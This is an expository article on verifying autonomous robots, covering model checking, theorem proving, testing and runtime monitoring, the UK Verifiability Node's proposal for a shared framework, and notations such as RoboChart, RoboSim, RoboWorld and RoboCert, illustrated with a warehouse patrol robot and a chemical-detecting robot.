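# A shared verification framework for autonomous systems, with notations for each specialism and assurance that lasts through operation

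## What it means to verify an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself how to reach its goals, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody can fully predict. Driverless cars are a familiar example, and Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe others that inspect nuclear plants, follow pipes along the seabed and fight fires from the air. Verification means establishing whether a system, or a model of it, meets stated requirements. Several kinds of specialist verify autonomous systems, but they use different tools and rarely connect their results, so researchers have proposed a shared framework to link them.

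"Autonomy" has no settled definition. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, identify it by independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, limited human intervention, and complex, unpredictable surroundings. The surroundings separate an autonomous system from an automated one. A robot in an assembly plant may work all day without help, but its owners control everything it will meet, so they can predict every decision it makes. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, instead emphasise the absence of human supervision, but concede that the boundary is blurred, since a robot may plan its own path towards a goal that a remote operator sets.

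A hypothetical robot patrols a warehouse at night. The manager gives it a list of aisles, and it plans its own route through them. A forward-facing sensor detects hazards, such as a fallen box or a person, and the robot stops before reaching them. The robot is modestly autonomous because nobody can list in advance where boxes will fall, whereas a cart that follows a painted line around a locked hall would not count as autonomous.

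### Requirements, properties, models and code

The manager's requirement, that the robot must not run into a hazard, is stated in ordinary English. A property is a mathematical statement that represents all or part of the requirement. A model is a simplified mathematical description of the robot and, usually, its surroundings. The implementation is the real robot's code and hardware.

A first model of the patrol robot needs only three modes (moving, turning, stopped) and a flag that is up while the sensor reports a hazard. A first property could be

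□(hazard → ◇stopped)

where □ means "at every moment" and ◇ means "then or later". The notation is linear temporal logic, and Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, call a formula of this shape a response property.

Errors can enter between any two of these levels. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot that hit the box and stopped an hour later would satisfy it. The model lets the robot stop instantly, which no real robot can do. Most formal verification checks a property against a model and leaves other methods to check that the code matches the model, but code can also be formally proved correct. The standard example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. Its verifiers proved the entire C implementation correct against a formal specification, as *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes.

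Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes verification from validation with two questions from the software engineer Barry Boehm. In verification one asks "Am I building the product right?", and in validation "Am I building the right product?" Suppose the patrol robot stops in front of every hazard, as required, and so blocks the fire exit whenever a box falls there. It passes verification, but the requirement was wrong, which is the kind of error validation is meant to find.

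### What each technique takes in and gives back

Formal methods are mathematically rigorous ways of specifying and checking systems. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 181 papers that applied them to robots. It counts 130 uses of model checking, 24 of runtime verification and 18 of theorem proving, and 31 papers that combined several formal approaches. The search terms named those three techniques, so the counts are a poor guide to how popular other techniques are.

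| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Executions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A model, usually finite, and a property | Yes, or a counterexample | All those of the model |
| Theorem proving | A model, a property, and a proof or hints towards one | A computer-checked proof, or an unfinished attempt | All those of the model, even with infinitely many states |
| Testing and simulation | The robot or a simulated copy, and chosen scenarios | A pass or fail for each scenario | Those that somebody ran |
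| Runtime verification | Events from a running robot, and a property | A verdict | One |

**Model checking** is an automatic search through all reachable states of a model for a violation of a property. Suppose the programmer makes the patrol robot read its sensor while moving but not while turning. A model checker will find that the property above fails and print a run that breaks it. In that run, the robot turns into an aisle, and the flag goes up during the turn because somebody crosses in front. The person has gone by the time the turn ends, and the robot patrols for ever without stopping. The engineer then has to judge what went wrong. The code may need to remember a hazard from the turn, or the property may be too strict because stopping for a person who has already left is pointless. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, reports that some people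 use model checkers for these counterexamples alone. If the search ends without finding one, no run of the model breaks the property.

The weak point of model checking is that the search has to finish. Suppose the full control software has five components (route planner, sensor handler, motor controller, radio and docking logic) with ten states each. Together they have up to 10⁵, or 100,000, combinations of states. Adding a battery level with 100 possible values raises that to 10 million, and adding a single 16-bit counter raises it to about 655 billion. In general, n components with m states each have up to mⁿ combinations. State explosion is the growth of a model's state count beyond what a model checker can search. Clarke and colleagues estimated that plain enumeration could handle around a million states. Symbolic methods, which represent huge sets of states by compact formulas, had handled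 some examples with more than 10¹²⁰ states. Those figures date from the late 2000s and computers have improved since, but in the worst case state explosion is unavoidable.

The usual remedy is abstraction. The stop rule does not depend on the exact charge, so the modeller can replace the 100 battery values with two, "enough" and "low", which reduces the 10 million combinations to 200,000. A theorem in the same lecture justifies this replacement. If the abstract model can match every step of the detailed one, and the two agree on the facts that the property refers to, then a property of all runs that holds for the abstract model also holds for the detailed one. However, the checker may report a counterexample that no real battery could produce, because the two-valued battery can fall from "enough" to "low" in one step, straight after a full charge. The modeller then has to add detail and search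 again.

**Theorem proving** means deriving a property by logical proof that a computer checks. It needs no enumeration, so it also works for infinitely many states, and the patrol robot has infinitely many as soon as its speed and distance are real numbers. Let the robot travel at speed v towards a stationary hazard at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a constant rate B. The proof rests on an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout:

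d ≥ v²/(2B)

The right-hand side is the braking distance. During braking, d shrinks at the rate v, and so does the braking distance, whose derivative is v·(−B)/B = −v. The inequality therefore holds until the robot stops, when d is still zero or more. Before braking, the controller has to keep the inequality true. If it decides every T seconds, it may cruise only while d ≥ vT + v²/(2B). With v = 1 m/s, B = 0.5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the robot must brake as soon as it finds the hazard less than 1.1 metres away. Mitsch and colleagues proved a fuller result of this kind for a ground rover among stationary and moving obstacles, and Luckcuck notes that their prover carried out 85% of the steps automatically.

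The old objection to theorem proving is that proofs take too much labour to construct, which *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gave as the reason industry had made little use of them. That objection is now much weaker. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, set an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to work on Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, and it proved all 4,257 lemmas of the four core modules without human help. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a workflow, with human review, that produced machine-checked proofs for more than thirty algorithms. These results concern software rather than vehicles in motion, but the same reasoning applies to vehicles. Since a computer checks every step, it hardly matters who or what wrote the proof. Who chose the statement still matters a great deal,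 because an agent could correctly prove the braking theorem for a robot whose real brakes are weaker than B.

**Testing and simulation** run the real robot, or a virtual copy, through chosen scenarios, so the results cover only a sample of possible situations. A robot that stops for boxes in two hundred places might still fail to stop for one somewhere else. Azaiez and colleagues quote Dijkstra's remark of 1969: "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Showing that failures are rare can take an impractical amount of testing. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving. To be 95% confident of meeting it from driving alone, assuming a constant accident rate, a team would need about three million hours without an accident, or some 340 years for one vehicle running day and night. Still, tests can cover conditions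 that models leave out, such as a greasy lens, and even crude simulations find real faults. Sotiropoulos and colleagues took 33 bugs from a robot's field test and, by Luckcuck's account, reproduced all but one in a low-fidelity simulation.

**Runtime verification** uses a monitor, a program usually much simpler than the system itself, to check a running system's events against a formal property. On the patrol robot, the monitor would read the hazard flag and the wheel speed. The missing deadline is again a problem, because no finite run can refute "the robot stops eventually" when the robot might still stop later. The engineer has to supply a property with a time limit, such as "the wheels stop turning within three seconds of the flag going up". The verdict applies to the real robot rather than a model of it, but it covers only one execution and may come too late to save the box. Leahy and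 colleagues point out that a monitor can detect that a vehicle's brakes have weakened but cannot by itself decide whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or halt altogether.

### Semantics and refinement

Semantics is the exact mathematical meaning of what someone writes in a notation. Diagrams need one more than they seem to. Draw an arrow labelled "hazard" from moving to stopped, and another labelled "corner" from moving to turning. If both events arrive together, which arrow does the robot follow? If a hazard arrives during a turn, does it wait or vanish? Two engineers can give different answers and both be faithful to the drawing. A common way to fix the answer is to translate the diagram into a transition system: a set of states, the initial ones among them, the permitted steps, and a label on each state listing the facts that hold there. Every run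 then produces a trace, its sequence of labels. A property φ picks out a set of acceptable traces, Words(φ), and in the definition that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues use, a model M satisfies φ when

Traces(M) ⊆ Words(φ)

Refinement applies the same idea to two models. A detailed model D refines an abstract model A when A allows every behaviour of D, or Traces(D) ⊆ Traces(A). If A satisfies φ, then D must satisfy it too, because every trace of D is also a trace of A. An engineer can therefore establish the stop rule once, on a small model, and keep it through a series of more detailed designs, provided that each refines the one before. However, if a trace is just a finite list of events, this definition doesn't require D to do anything. A robot that never leaves its dock refines every patrol model, since every model allows the empty list. Stronger versions of refinement also take into account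 what a system may refuse to do.

### When the surroundings differ from the model

A guarantee obtained on a model applies to the robot only if the model's assumptions hold in the aisle. Suppose somebody mops the floor, and the braking rate falls from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s². The robot still brakes about 1.1 metres from the box, but it now needs 1.67 metres to stop, so it hits the box at roughly 0.6 m/s. The proof is still correct, but it assumes a dry floor. Luckcuck calls this difference between design-time models and the world the "reality gap".

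Designers can assume the worst braking rate they consider possible, but the robot will then usually stop earlier than it needs to. They can also assign probabilities to wet floors and compute the chance of a collision, but the result is only as good as the estimates. Neither approach helps with conditions that nobody thought to model. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* warns that a new environment, a new regulation or experience in service can also invalidate results that were sound at the time. The remaining option is to check the assumptions themselves while the system runs.

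In *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, Ishii (2026) tested how often the assumptions behind a proof held in simulated driving. Autoware is an open-source driving system whose controller steers a car towards a series of waypoints. Ishii wrote a simplified model of the controller and car, and used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the modelled car stays within a margin of its planned arc and that its speed is in the right range whenever it comes close to the waypoint. Ishii then set up 163 simulated driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, cut the recordings into stretches that each led to a waypoint, and tested the model's assumptions on every stretch. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the assumptions and reached the waypoint in 83.9% of stretches in a simple simulator and 77.3% in a more detailed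 one.

The proof does not cover the other 16 to 23% of stretches, though the car reached the waypoint in a few of them anyway. In every stretch where the car met the assumptions, it reached the waypoint. This is encouraging, but it is a result from samples and the proof does not guarantee it. Ishii proved that some sequence of controls leads to the waypoint, but Autoware may choose a different one. All the driving took place in simulators, so performance on a real wet road remains untested.

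### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. Leahy and colleagues contrast it with the older habit of claiming that a system is verified because its makers followed an all-purpose standard. For the patrol robot, the top claim might be that it does not hit hazards in this warehouse, with smaller claims supporting it. Model checking shows that the decision logic always commands a stop, and the braking proof shows that the command comes early enough. Two hundred tests suggest that the sensor detects boxes from at least 1.1 metres, and a monitor checks whether the floor still gives the brakes enough grip. Engineers often draw such arguments as diagrams, for instance in Goal Structuring Notation.

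Verification is weakest where the results of different techniques have to be combined. For example, a hazard is a flag in the model checker's input, a point at distance d in the proof, and a cardboard box in the tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* leaves open in 2026 whether techniques applied to different parts of a system verify the same property. It also leaves open how to combine results that deserve different degrees of confidence into a single argument that its makers can defend.

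## The case for one framework

In November 2020 a group of British universities began work on a framework to connect the results of different verification techniques. Their project, the Verifiability Node, was one of several nodes in the £33 million Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) programme of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. Mohammad Mousavi, then at the University of Leicester, led the project, which received £3 million. RoboStar, a University of York group that develops notations and tools for robot software, was a partner. RoboStar's launch announcement, *£6M awarded to interdisciplinary projects on verification and resilience of autonomous systems* (2020), lists computer science, mathematics, mechanical engineering, human-computer interaction and ethics among the disciplines involved.

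### What the Node proposed

In the framework planned in *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2022), specialists write models in notations suited to their own work. The framework connects these models, analyses them together and translates the results back into each specialist's terms. Specialists can keep their familiar notations, since Mousavi and colleagues consider a single language, tool or technique for everything "not feasible or desirable".

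For the patrol robot, a software engineer might draw the modes as a state diagram, a control engineer might write equations for the braking, and a safety officer might record which aisles the cleaners mop. Each model could be correct, yet together they imply a collision, because the robot can't stop from 1 m/s within 1.1 metres on a wet floor. Ideally, the framework would show the control engineer a speed limit of 0.78 m/s for a braking rate of 0.3 m/s², show the software engineer that the diagram lacks a slow mode, and give the safety officer a list of aisles to close until they dry.

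Mousavi and colleagues also want to verify why a system acts as it does. A machine that makes its own decisions might work reliably towards a goal that harms its user, so they ask for evidence of "beneficiality", meaning that its decisions are for the user's benefit. According to the Autonomy and Verification Network, its Manchester team works on high-level decisions about matters such as ethics and regulations. The framework therefore also has to connect the concerns of lawyers and ethicists with those of the other specialists.

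The long-term aim was a "verified autonomy store", which the TAS Verifiability Node's *Vision* describes as a UK repository inspired by app stores, with a time horizon of about ten years. Each component would come with its software, design models, models of the platforms and environments it suits, the properties it satisfies, and the evidence for them. The store would verify each component on submission and after every update, and would add new evidence, such as test results from deployment.

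Suppose the patrol robot's braking controller were in the store, and the maker of a hospital trolley downloaded it. The trolley also travels at 1 m/s, but its brakes can slow it at only 0.3 m/s². The braking proof holds for any constant braking rate, so the maker can change one number and find that the trolley must start braking 1.77 metres from a hazard. The sensor tests are harder to reuse, because they showed that the sensor detects boxes from 1.1 metres, which is too close for the trolley, and they didn't include hospital beds. A useful store would have to tell the maker which evidence still applies.

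Mousavi and colleagues also want the store to cover the properties of whole systems assembled from its components. A store with only 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs and far more combinations of three or more, so nobody could verify them all in advance. The evidence for each component would have to be in a form that other engineers can build on.

### Four premises

Mousavi and colleagues do not set out their argument as a series of steps, but it depends on four claims:

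- No single technique can verify a whole autonomous system.
- No single language suits all the specialists involved.
- Unconnected results leave gaps where components meet.
- Systems change after deployment, so verification results must be reusable.

The claim that autonomous systems need more than one verification technique is hard to dispute. A finite search of the patrol robot's modes cannot cover every real-valued speed, and a proof about braking does not show that the sensor will recognise a box. Mousavi and colleagues add that the right techniques depend on whether a system decides by following rules fixed in advance, adapting to feedback, or reasoning about its own goals.

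One group at the workshop behind *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* tried to make the choice of verification technique more systematic. It rated case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, including how open the surroundings are, how complex the perception is and how quickly a human would have to take over. Scores for takeover time ranged from 1 to 5. The group proposed rating verification techniques on the same scales, so that an engineer could see which technique fits which system. The group acknowledged that its ratings were subjective, and they mainly show that different systems need different techniques. The stronger claim that a single system needs several techniques is better supported by what each technique leaves out.

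The evidence about languages is more mixed. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock (2018), in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods*, explain that modelling notations usually abstract from the world in one way. Some, such as Z and B, describe how a system's stored state changes, while others, such as CSP, describe the events it exchanges with its surroundings. A large enough language could include both, along with probabilities and equations of motion, but a model that uses all of these is difficult for any tool to analyse. Drawing on the experience of UML, the diagram language with which software engineers tried to unify their notations in the 1990s, they recommend unifying the meaning while letting the notation vary.

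However, people have to learn each extra notation and maintain a tool for it, and the practitioners whose views Gleirscher and colleagues report already found formal methods hard to learn. It therefore makes sense to have more than one notation, but possibly far fewer than one per specialist.

Gaps between components arise easily. Suppose the patrol robot's sensor sits 0.2 metres behind its front bumper. The sensor team measures distance from the lens and shows that the robot detects boxes from 1.1 metres. The control team measures from the bumper and proves that 1.1 metres is enough to stop in. Both results are correct, but a box first detected 1.1 metres from the lens is only 0.9 metres from the bumper. The robot hits it at 0.3 to 0.45 m/s, depending on when the controller next makes a decision.

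*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* identifies the same danger in practice. Different teams often develop the subsystems independently, which makes unexpected interactions more likely. Nobody knows how often such faults cause accidents. Gleirscher and colleagues describe a study of 377 public incident reports from aviation, road transport, rail, energy and other sectors. The reports rarely documented root causes in enough detail to draw useful conclusions about the technology involved, so they cannot be used to count the accidents that began at an interface.

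The last premise is that systems change after deployment. The TAS Functionality Node, a sister project, concluded that letting systems change their functions over time affects how engineers must specify, design and verify them. UKRI's *CyPhyAssure* describes a related project that aimed to re-certify a robot automatically when the models of its behaviour change, perhaps through machine learning.

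Results do not strictly have to be reusable, because an engineer could verify the whole system again after every change. This becomes more practical as AI agents make proofs easier to produce, but physical tests remain slow, as does any proof search that runs into state explosion. Even an engineer who can redo everything needs to know which changes require it, so somebody has to record which results depend on which assumptions. If the cleaners switch to a more slippery floor polish, the record should show that the change affects the braking rate but not the proof about corner turns.

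### From connection to a common semantics

Together, the premises make a good case for connecting results, but they do not show that this requires a common semantics, meaning one mathematical account of what every notation means. A common semantics alone would not have prevented the collision caused by the sensor's position, because both teams' distances would have been valid real numbers. The teams needed to write down where they measured from. Likewise, a table of assumptions and the results that depend on them can guide re-verification without any shared mathematics.

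The argument also needs a premise that Gleirscher and colleagues report: methods and notations cannot be properly integrated without a unifying semantics. The patrol robot shows why someone might believe this. Suppose the planner's notation stores a hazard event that arrives during a turn, while the motor controller's notation discards it. Both teams agree on what counts as a hazard, but their models behave differently. Finding the mismatch by analysis requires describing both behaviours in the same mathematical terms.

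But only the events that cross that one interface need such a description. Engineers can also give each component a contract and describe its internals in whatever semantics suits them. This approach competes with the Node's.

A common semantics can also reduce the number of translations needed when every notation must exchange results with every other. Connecting six notations directly in pairs takes 15 translations, whereas connecting each to a common semantics takes six. With twenty notations, the numbers are 190 and 20. In many robots, however, information passes mainly between neighbouring components, from sensor to planner to controller, and a chain of six notations needs only five translations. Translating into a semantics that can express time, probability and continuous motion may also be much harder than translating into a similar notation.

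Gleirscher and colleagues take mechanical engineering as their model for unification. The same computer drawing of a machine part can be used to make calculations about its dimensions and to generate instructions for the machine that cuts it, because both tasks rely on geometry. Most engineers who use such software never see the mathematics. The precedent is attractive, but geometry was a mature subject long before anyone wrote drawing software, whereas in 2019 Gleirscher and colleagues knew of no semantics that unified the disciplines involved in dependable systems. The Node's candidate was Unifying Theories of Programming (UTP), a method of giving different languages a common meaning as logical relations between observations. But Mousavi and colleagues wrote of links between the "different semantics used", a phrase that would also fit several semantics with translations between them.

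### What the Node delivered

By 2022 the Node had produced parts of the framework. Mousavi and colleagues list a first generation of languages for stating properties and operational requirements and work on heterogeneous semantics in UTP and the theorem prover Isabelle. The researchers had built a way to compose several kinds of model for a robot arm that helps people dress. They had also developed runtime monitors and formally verified some ethical concerns and human-level rules, including regulations for road junctions. Much of the work on semantics was still to come, including its mechanisation in Isabelle for new notations.

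Around 2023, the home page of the TAS Verifiability Node listed 63 publications and offered four free tools. HyConf tests whether a system that combines software with physical parts conforms to its model. RoboTool supports graphical modelling of robots, MCAPL is for prototyping programming languages for decision-making agents, and ROSMonitoring provides runtime verification for robots built on the common ROS software. Each has its own download, and the page presents no combined product. Some of this technology already existed in 2020, when Ana Cavalcanti, the Node's deputy leader, said she expected the project to "improve and extend" RoboStar's existing notations and technology. The Node also contributed to two IEEE standards projects, on transparency and on fail-safe design.

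Aarhus University's *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Verifiability* gives the project's duration as 42 months, which, counted from November 2020, ends in spring 2024. In March 2024, a stand called "Verified Autonomy" presented "a unifying framework to quickly and easily verify complex autonomous systems", according to the UKRI TAS programme's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024). Neither the showcase brochure nor the Node's list of tools mentions a store, and there is no public sign that one ever opened. The Node left useful tools and theory, but it did not use a working store to test the central claim that a stranger can download a component, combine it with others and rely on the evidence that comes with it.

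### Cost and industrial uptake

Mousavi and colleagues expected the store to reduce the "prohibitively high costs" of ad hoc verification, but they give no figures. The closest support is an argument that Gleirscher and colleagues report about families of similar systems: writing the first formal model is expensive, but from the second or third application onwards, the benefit can be up to ten times the cumulative cost of maintaining it. If that is right, a store makes most sense for components that many similar robots use, such as braking controllers, and least for one-off machines.

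Their analysis of strengths and weaknesses is now partly out of date. In 2019 they found little evidence that formal methods work in practice, and most of it was anecdotal. The evidence seldom came from comparative studies, and much of it came from research laboratories. Practitioners thought the methods were promising but expensive and hard to fit into existing processes. The main safety standards "highly recommend" formal methods for the riskiest systems but don't require them.

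In an estimate that Gleirscher and colleagues quote, Jones and Bonsignour supposed that Windows 7 contained about 32,000 algorithms to prove correct and that one engineer at the time could prove four a day, which comes to about 36 years of work. At that rate, the 4,257 lemmas that Kan and colleagues' AI agent proved would have taken an engineer almost five years, though proving a lemma and proving an algorithm are not equal amounts of work.

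Other obstacles have changed less. Gleirscher and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of the causes of safety-critical software incidents were specification errors, which easier proofs do not correct. They also found no agreed method for integrating formal techniques, although Clarke and Wing called for integration in the mid-1990s and a conference series on it began in 1999. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop in which Gleirscher and Woodcock took part, still treats the problem as unsolved.

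The report says that some techniques well known to academics have not become regular practice in industry, and that a lack of shared benchmarks makes it hard to compare approaches or transfer them. It finds the clearest successes in closed factories and warehouses, where engineers can tightly limit what the system will encounter. But it gives no adoption figures, and only one of its listed organisers and participants worked for a company. It is therefore better evidence of what researchers believe about industry than of what companies do.

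The workshop's participants, who included Cavalcanti and several other Node researchers, split into three groups to sketch a roadmap. Its technical aims include a practical toolkit for linking the products of different verification techniques, much like the framework that the Node had set out to build. The published report adds a table of deliverables, which it offers as a starting point:

| Within 10 years | In 10 to 20 years | After 20 years or more |
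|---|---|---|
| Benchmark case studies | Languages for component contracts | Systems that monitor and verify themselves |
| Standard terminology | Automatic generation of monitors | Broad acceptance by regulators |
| Standard scoring rubrics | Reusable patterns for assurance cases | Certified systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning |
| Templates for evidence | Interoperable tools | |

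Counting from the report's publication in 2026, interoperable tools would arrive between 2036 and 2046, whereas the Node had hoped to have its store by about 2030. The report does not explain its dates, and they may be too cautious for translators and monitors, which mostly involve programming and proof and so suit AI agents well. Agreeing on terminology and persuading regulators are different kinds of task, and the participants expected persuading regulators to take significant time.

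## Notations for robot software, hardware and surroundings

A domain-specific notation is a small language, graphical or textual, for one kind of specialist or problem. Roboticists already use an informal one, the state machine, in which boxes stand for modes of behaviour and arrows for changes between them. In *Modelling and Verification of Timed Robotic Controllers* (2017), Ribeiro, Miyazawa and colleagues studied a published state machine for a swarm of robots that push a tall object towards a goal. One arrow sends a robot back to searching when it has "lost object for > Ta". The diagram does not show whether the robot abandons its current movement as soon as Ta runs out or completes it first. Even with the published implementation details, Ribeiro and colleagues could not tell whether another team could build the controller correctly.

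They then remodelled the controller in RoboChart, a state-machine notation for robot control software with a formal semantics. The new version has the same seven main states but adds smaller states inside them for details the original left unclear. For example, a robot has to keep counting its neighbours while it pushes.

A useful notation must let engineers work with familiar diagrams or words and ready-made concepts such as sensors and deadlines. It also needs rules that define which diagrams are complete and exactly what each one means, so that a computer can process them. The translation from diagram to mathematics should be automatic, because otherwise engineers need a formal-methods expert for every change. RoboChart's editor, RoboTool, generates the mathematical models and runs model checkers on them.

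### A chemical detector in RoboChart

*Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (Ye, Foster and Woodcock, 2023) describes a robot that searches for dangerous gas. It wanders at random, avoiding obstacles, until it finds gas at or above a set intensity. It then drops a flag and stops.

The outermost diagram of a RoboChart model is the module, which contains a robotic platform and one or more controllers. The platform represents the hardware as a list of services. Here it reports gas readings, obstacles and distance travelled through the events `gas`, `obstacle` and `odometer`, drops a flag on request, and offers the operations `move`, `randomWalk` and `shortRandomWalk`. None of these services depends on wheels or tracks, so the same software model suits any vehicle that offers them.

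One controller interprets the gas readings and the other moves the robot. A controller can run several state machines in parallel, but each of these has only one. The machine GasAnalysis sends the command `resume` if there is no gas, `turn` if there is gas below the threshold, and `stop` if the gas reaches the threshold. The machine Movement responds to these commands and has seven states:

| State | What the robot does |
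|---|---|
| Waiting | Walks at random until a command arrives |
| Going | Heads towards faint gas |
| Avoiding | Changes direction after meeting an obstacle |
| TryingAgain | Heads towards the gas once more |
| AvoidingAgain | Checks whether it is stuck after another obstacle |
| GettingOut | Makes a short random walk to escape |
| Found | Drops the flag and finishes |

An arrow between states can carry a trigger event, a clock reset, a guard (a condition that must hold) and an action. If the robot meets a crate while in the state Going, it follows the arrow to Avoiding. This arrow has the trigger `obstacle?l`, which stores the obstacle's location in the variable `l`, and the reset `#T`, which sets the clock T to zero. The robot then stores its odometer reading as d₀, changes direction and waits for a fixed period, `evadeTime`, while the change takes effect. If it still detects faint gas,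 a `turn` command takes it to TryingAgain. If it meets another obstacle in that state, it stores a new odometer reading, d₁, and enters AvoidingAgain.

The software now tests whether the robot is stuck. Let D be the distance that counts as progress and P the time allowed for it. The robot is stuck if

d₁ − d₀ < D and since(T) ≥ P

where since(T) is the time since the last reset of T. With D = 1 metre and P = 10 time units, a robot that has moved 0.3 metres in 12 units is stuck and goes to GettingOut. A robot that has moved 0.3 metres in four units returns to Avoiding, because it may simply have had too little time.

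The arrow back to Avoiding also resets T, so if a robot in a tight corner meets an obstacle every four time units, T never reaches 10 and the robot never tries to get out. A designer could prevent this by making `evadeTime` at least as long as P, since T keeps running during the wait. An informal label such as "stuck for too long" would have hidden the problem.

In RoboChart, operations take no time, and a machine follows an arrow as soon as it can. Time passes only at an explicit wait or while a machine sits in a state until something happens. Miyazawa, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoboChart Reference Manual* that the command to change direction probably just sets a few values in the motors' electronics, so the model needs the `evadeTime` wait to represent the physical turn. Without it, the modelled robot would turn instantly. Designers can also set deadlines, such as `stop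 <{0}`, which requires the event `stop` to happen at once.

A precise model can still be wrong. RoboStar's *Autonomous Chemical Detector* records that an early version of Movement could not respond to some commands in some states, so the modellers added the missing arrows.

Movement leaves the random walk to the platform and contains no probabilities. *Probabilistic modelling and verification using RoboChart and PRISM* (Ye, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2021) introduced probabilistic junctions, points where an arrow splits into branches with their own probabilities. *RoboCertProb* (Ye and Woodcock, 2024) uses one to model a robot that flips a coin before each step and moves left with probability p or right with probability 1 − p. The robot halts for good after a set number of steps without returning to its starting point. With a fair coin, a limit of two steps and room to move, the probability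 that it has halted is 1/2 after two steps and 3/4 after four.

Designers can also leave a choice open without giving probabilities. In another model by Ye and colleagues, a robot in the middle of a corridor may move in either direction. A proof about that robot has to cover both directions, however unlikely one may be in practice.

### RoboSim for simulation and hardware

A RoboChart machine responds to an event immediately, but a simulation works in cycles, reading its inputs at fixed intervals. RoboSim is the companion notation for simulations. Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues explain in *RoboStar technology* that an obstacle that appears between two readings has no effect until the next one. With a half-second cycle, the patrol robot moving at 1 m/s could travel half a metre before its software responded.

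RoboTool can generate a RoboSim model from a RoboChart model and guarantee that the two behave consistently. However, the guarantee assumes that no events happen between readings, and people in a warehouse will cause some. Engineers have to choose a cycle short enough that the delay before the next reading does not matter, or account for the delay explicitly, as the braking proof did with its term vT.

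RoboSim also describes hardware. Its d-model describes the control software, and its p-model uses block diagrams and equations to describe the robot's body and how it moves. A platform mapping connects the two models by defining each event, variable and operation of the software in terms of continuous physical quantities. For the chemical detector, it might define `obstacle` as a measured distance below 0.5 metres, and `move` as a target speed for each wheel. The mapping is a natural place to record the point from which a distance is measured, and doing so would have exposed the patrol robot's 0.2-metre error between lens and bumper.

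### RoboWorld for surroundings

A simulation needs one particular warehouse, whereas a proof should cover every warehouse where the robot might work. Roboticists usually have limits in mind, such as the strongest wind or the steepest floor, but Baxter, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) observe in *RoboWorld* that roboticists rarely record these limits precisely, if at all. Without that record, a tool may generate tests for situations that cannot arise, or report a collision that happens only because the robot started too close to the obstacle.

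RoboWorld is a notation for writing these assumptions in controlled English, which restricts grammar and vocabulary so that software can translate it into mathematics. Carvalho gives this example in *Roboworld*: "The distance from the nest to the source is greater than 1 m." The sentence gives only a lower limit on the distance, so the resulting model represents all the places that satisfy it.

Baxter and colleagues wrote a RoboWorld document for a firefighting drone. Its assumptions include a three-dimensional arena with flat ground, one building, any number of fires and a home region. The arena's width and depth are fixed, but its height has only a lower limit, which depends on the height of the building. The drone carries a water tank that can be full or empty. The document also has mappings, which connect this world to the software by defining what must be true around the drone for events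 such as `fireDetected` to occur.

The language fills some gaps with defaults. If the writer doesn't mention wind or rain, there is none, and if the writer doesn't give the robot's starting position, the robot may start anywhere in the arena. The position default is cautious because it makes a proof cover more cases. The weather default makes a proof cover fewer cases, since a writer who forgets about wind has assumed still air. A reviewer should therefore check what a document omits as well as what it contains.

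Baxter and colleagues keep these assumptions separate from the software model so that engineers can reuse the model elsewhere. The separation also lets them analyse the software with simpler methods that treat time as a series of steps, and model continuous motion only for questions about the whole system.

### RoboCert and FRET for properties

To check a model, an engineer also has to state what it should do. Windsor and Cavalcanti explain in *RoboCert* that users of RoboChart's earlier property language had to be experts in the underlying mathematics. RoboCert instead uses sequence diagrams, which many software engineers know from UML. Each component has a vertical line, time runs down the page, and horizontal arrows represent messages.

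In one example, a robot collects items and avoids obstacles. One diagram allows any messages until an `obstacle` event occurs. The robot must then begin to turn in zero time units, without making any other movement first, and after that anything may happen. Another diagram describes one possible run: an obstacle, an immediate turn, a wait of one time unit and an immediate stop. Engineers can therefore require a behaviour in every run or check only that it is possible.

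RoboCert can also express that a robot must be ready to act. If an engineer marks a message as "hot", the model must be able to accept it whenever a run reaches that message. Marking the command to start a patrol as hot would catch a robot that never leaves its dock because it refuses every command. A check on traces alone can miss this fault.

Ye and Woodcock designed RoboCertProb, a controlled English notation for questions about probability. An engineer could write the same properties directly in a probabilistic temporal logic, but would then have to find the right states in the model that RoboTool generates for the checker. That model no longer resembles the diagram, because RoboTool flattens the components and adds states during translation. Ye and Woodcock used RoboCertProb to analyse controllers for a painting robot and for a farm robot that treats plants with ultraviolet light.

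Users of these notations still need some mathematics. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) report in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* that RoboChart's controlled-English property language works well for simple checks, such as whether the software can reach a state where it can do nothing more. For more complex properties, users still have to write CSP, the mathematical language of communicating processes behind RoboChart, and know the names that RoboTool gives to parts of the translated model.

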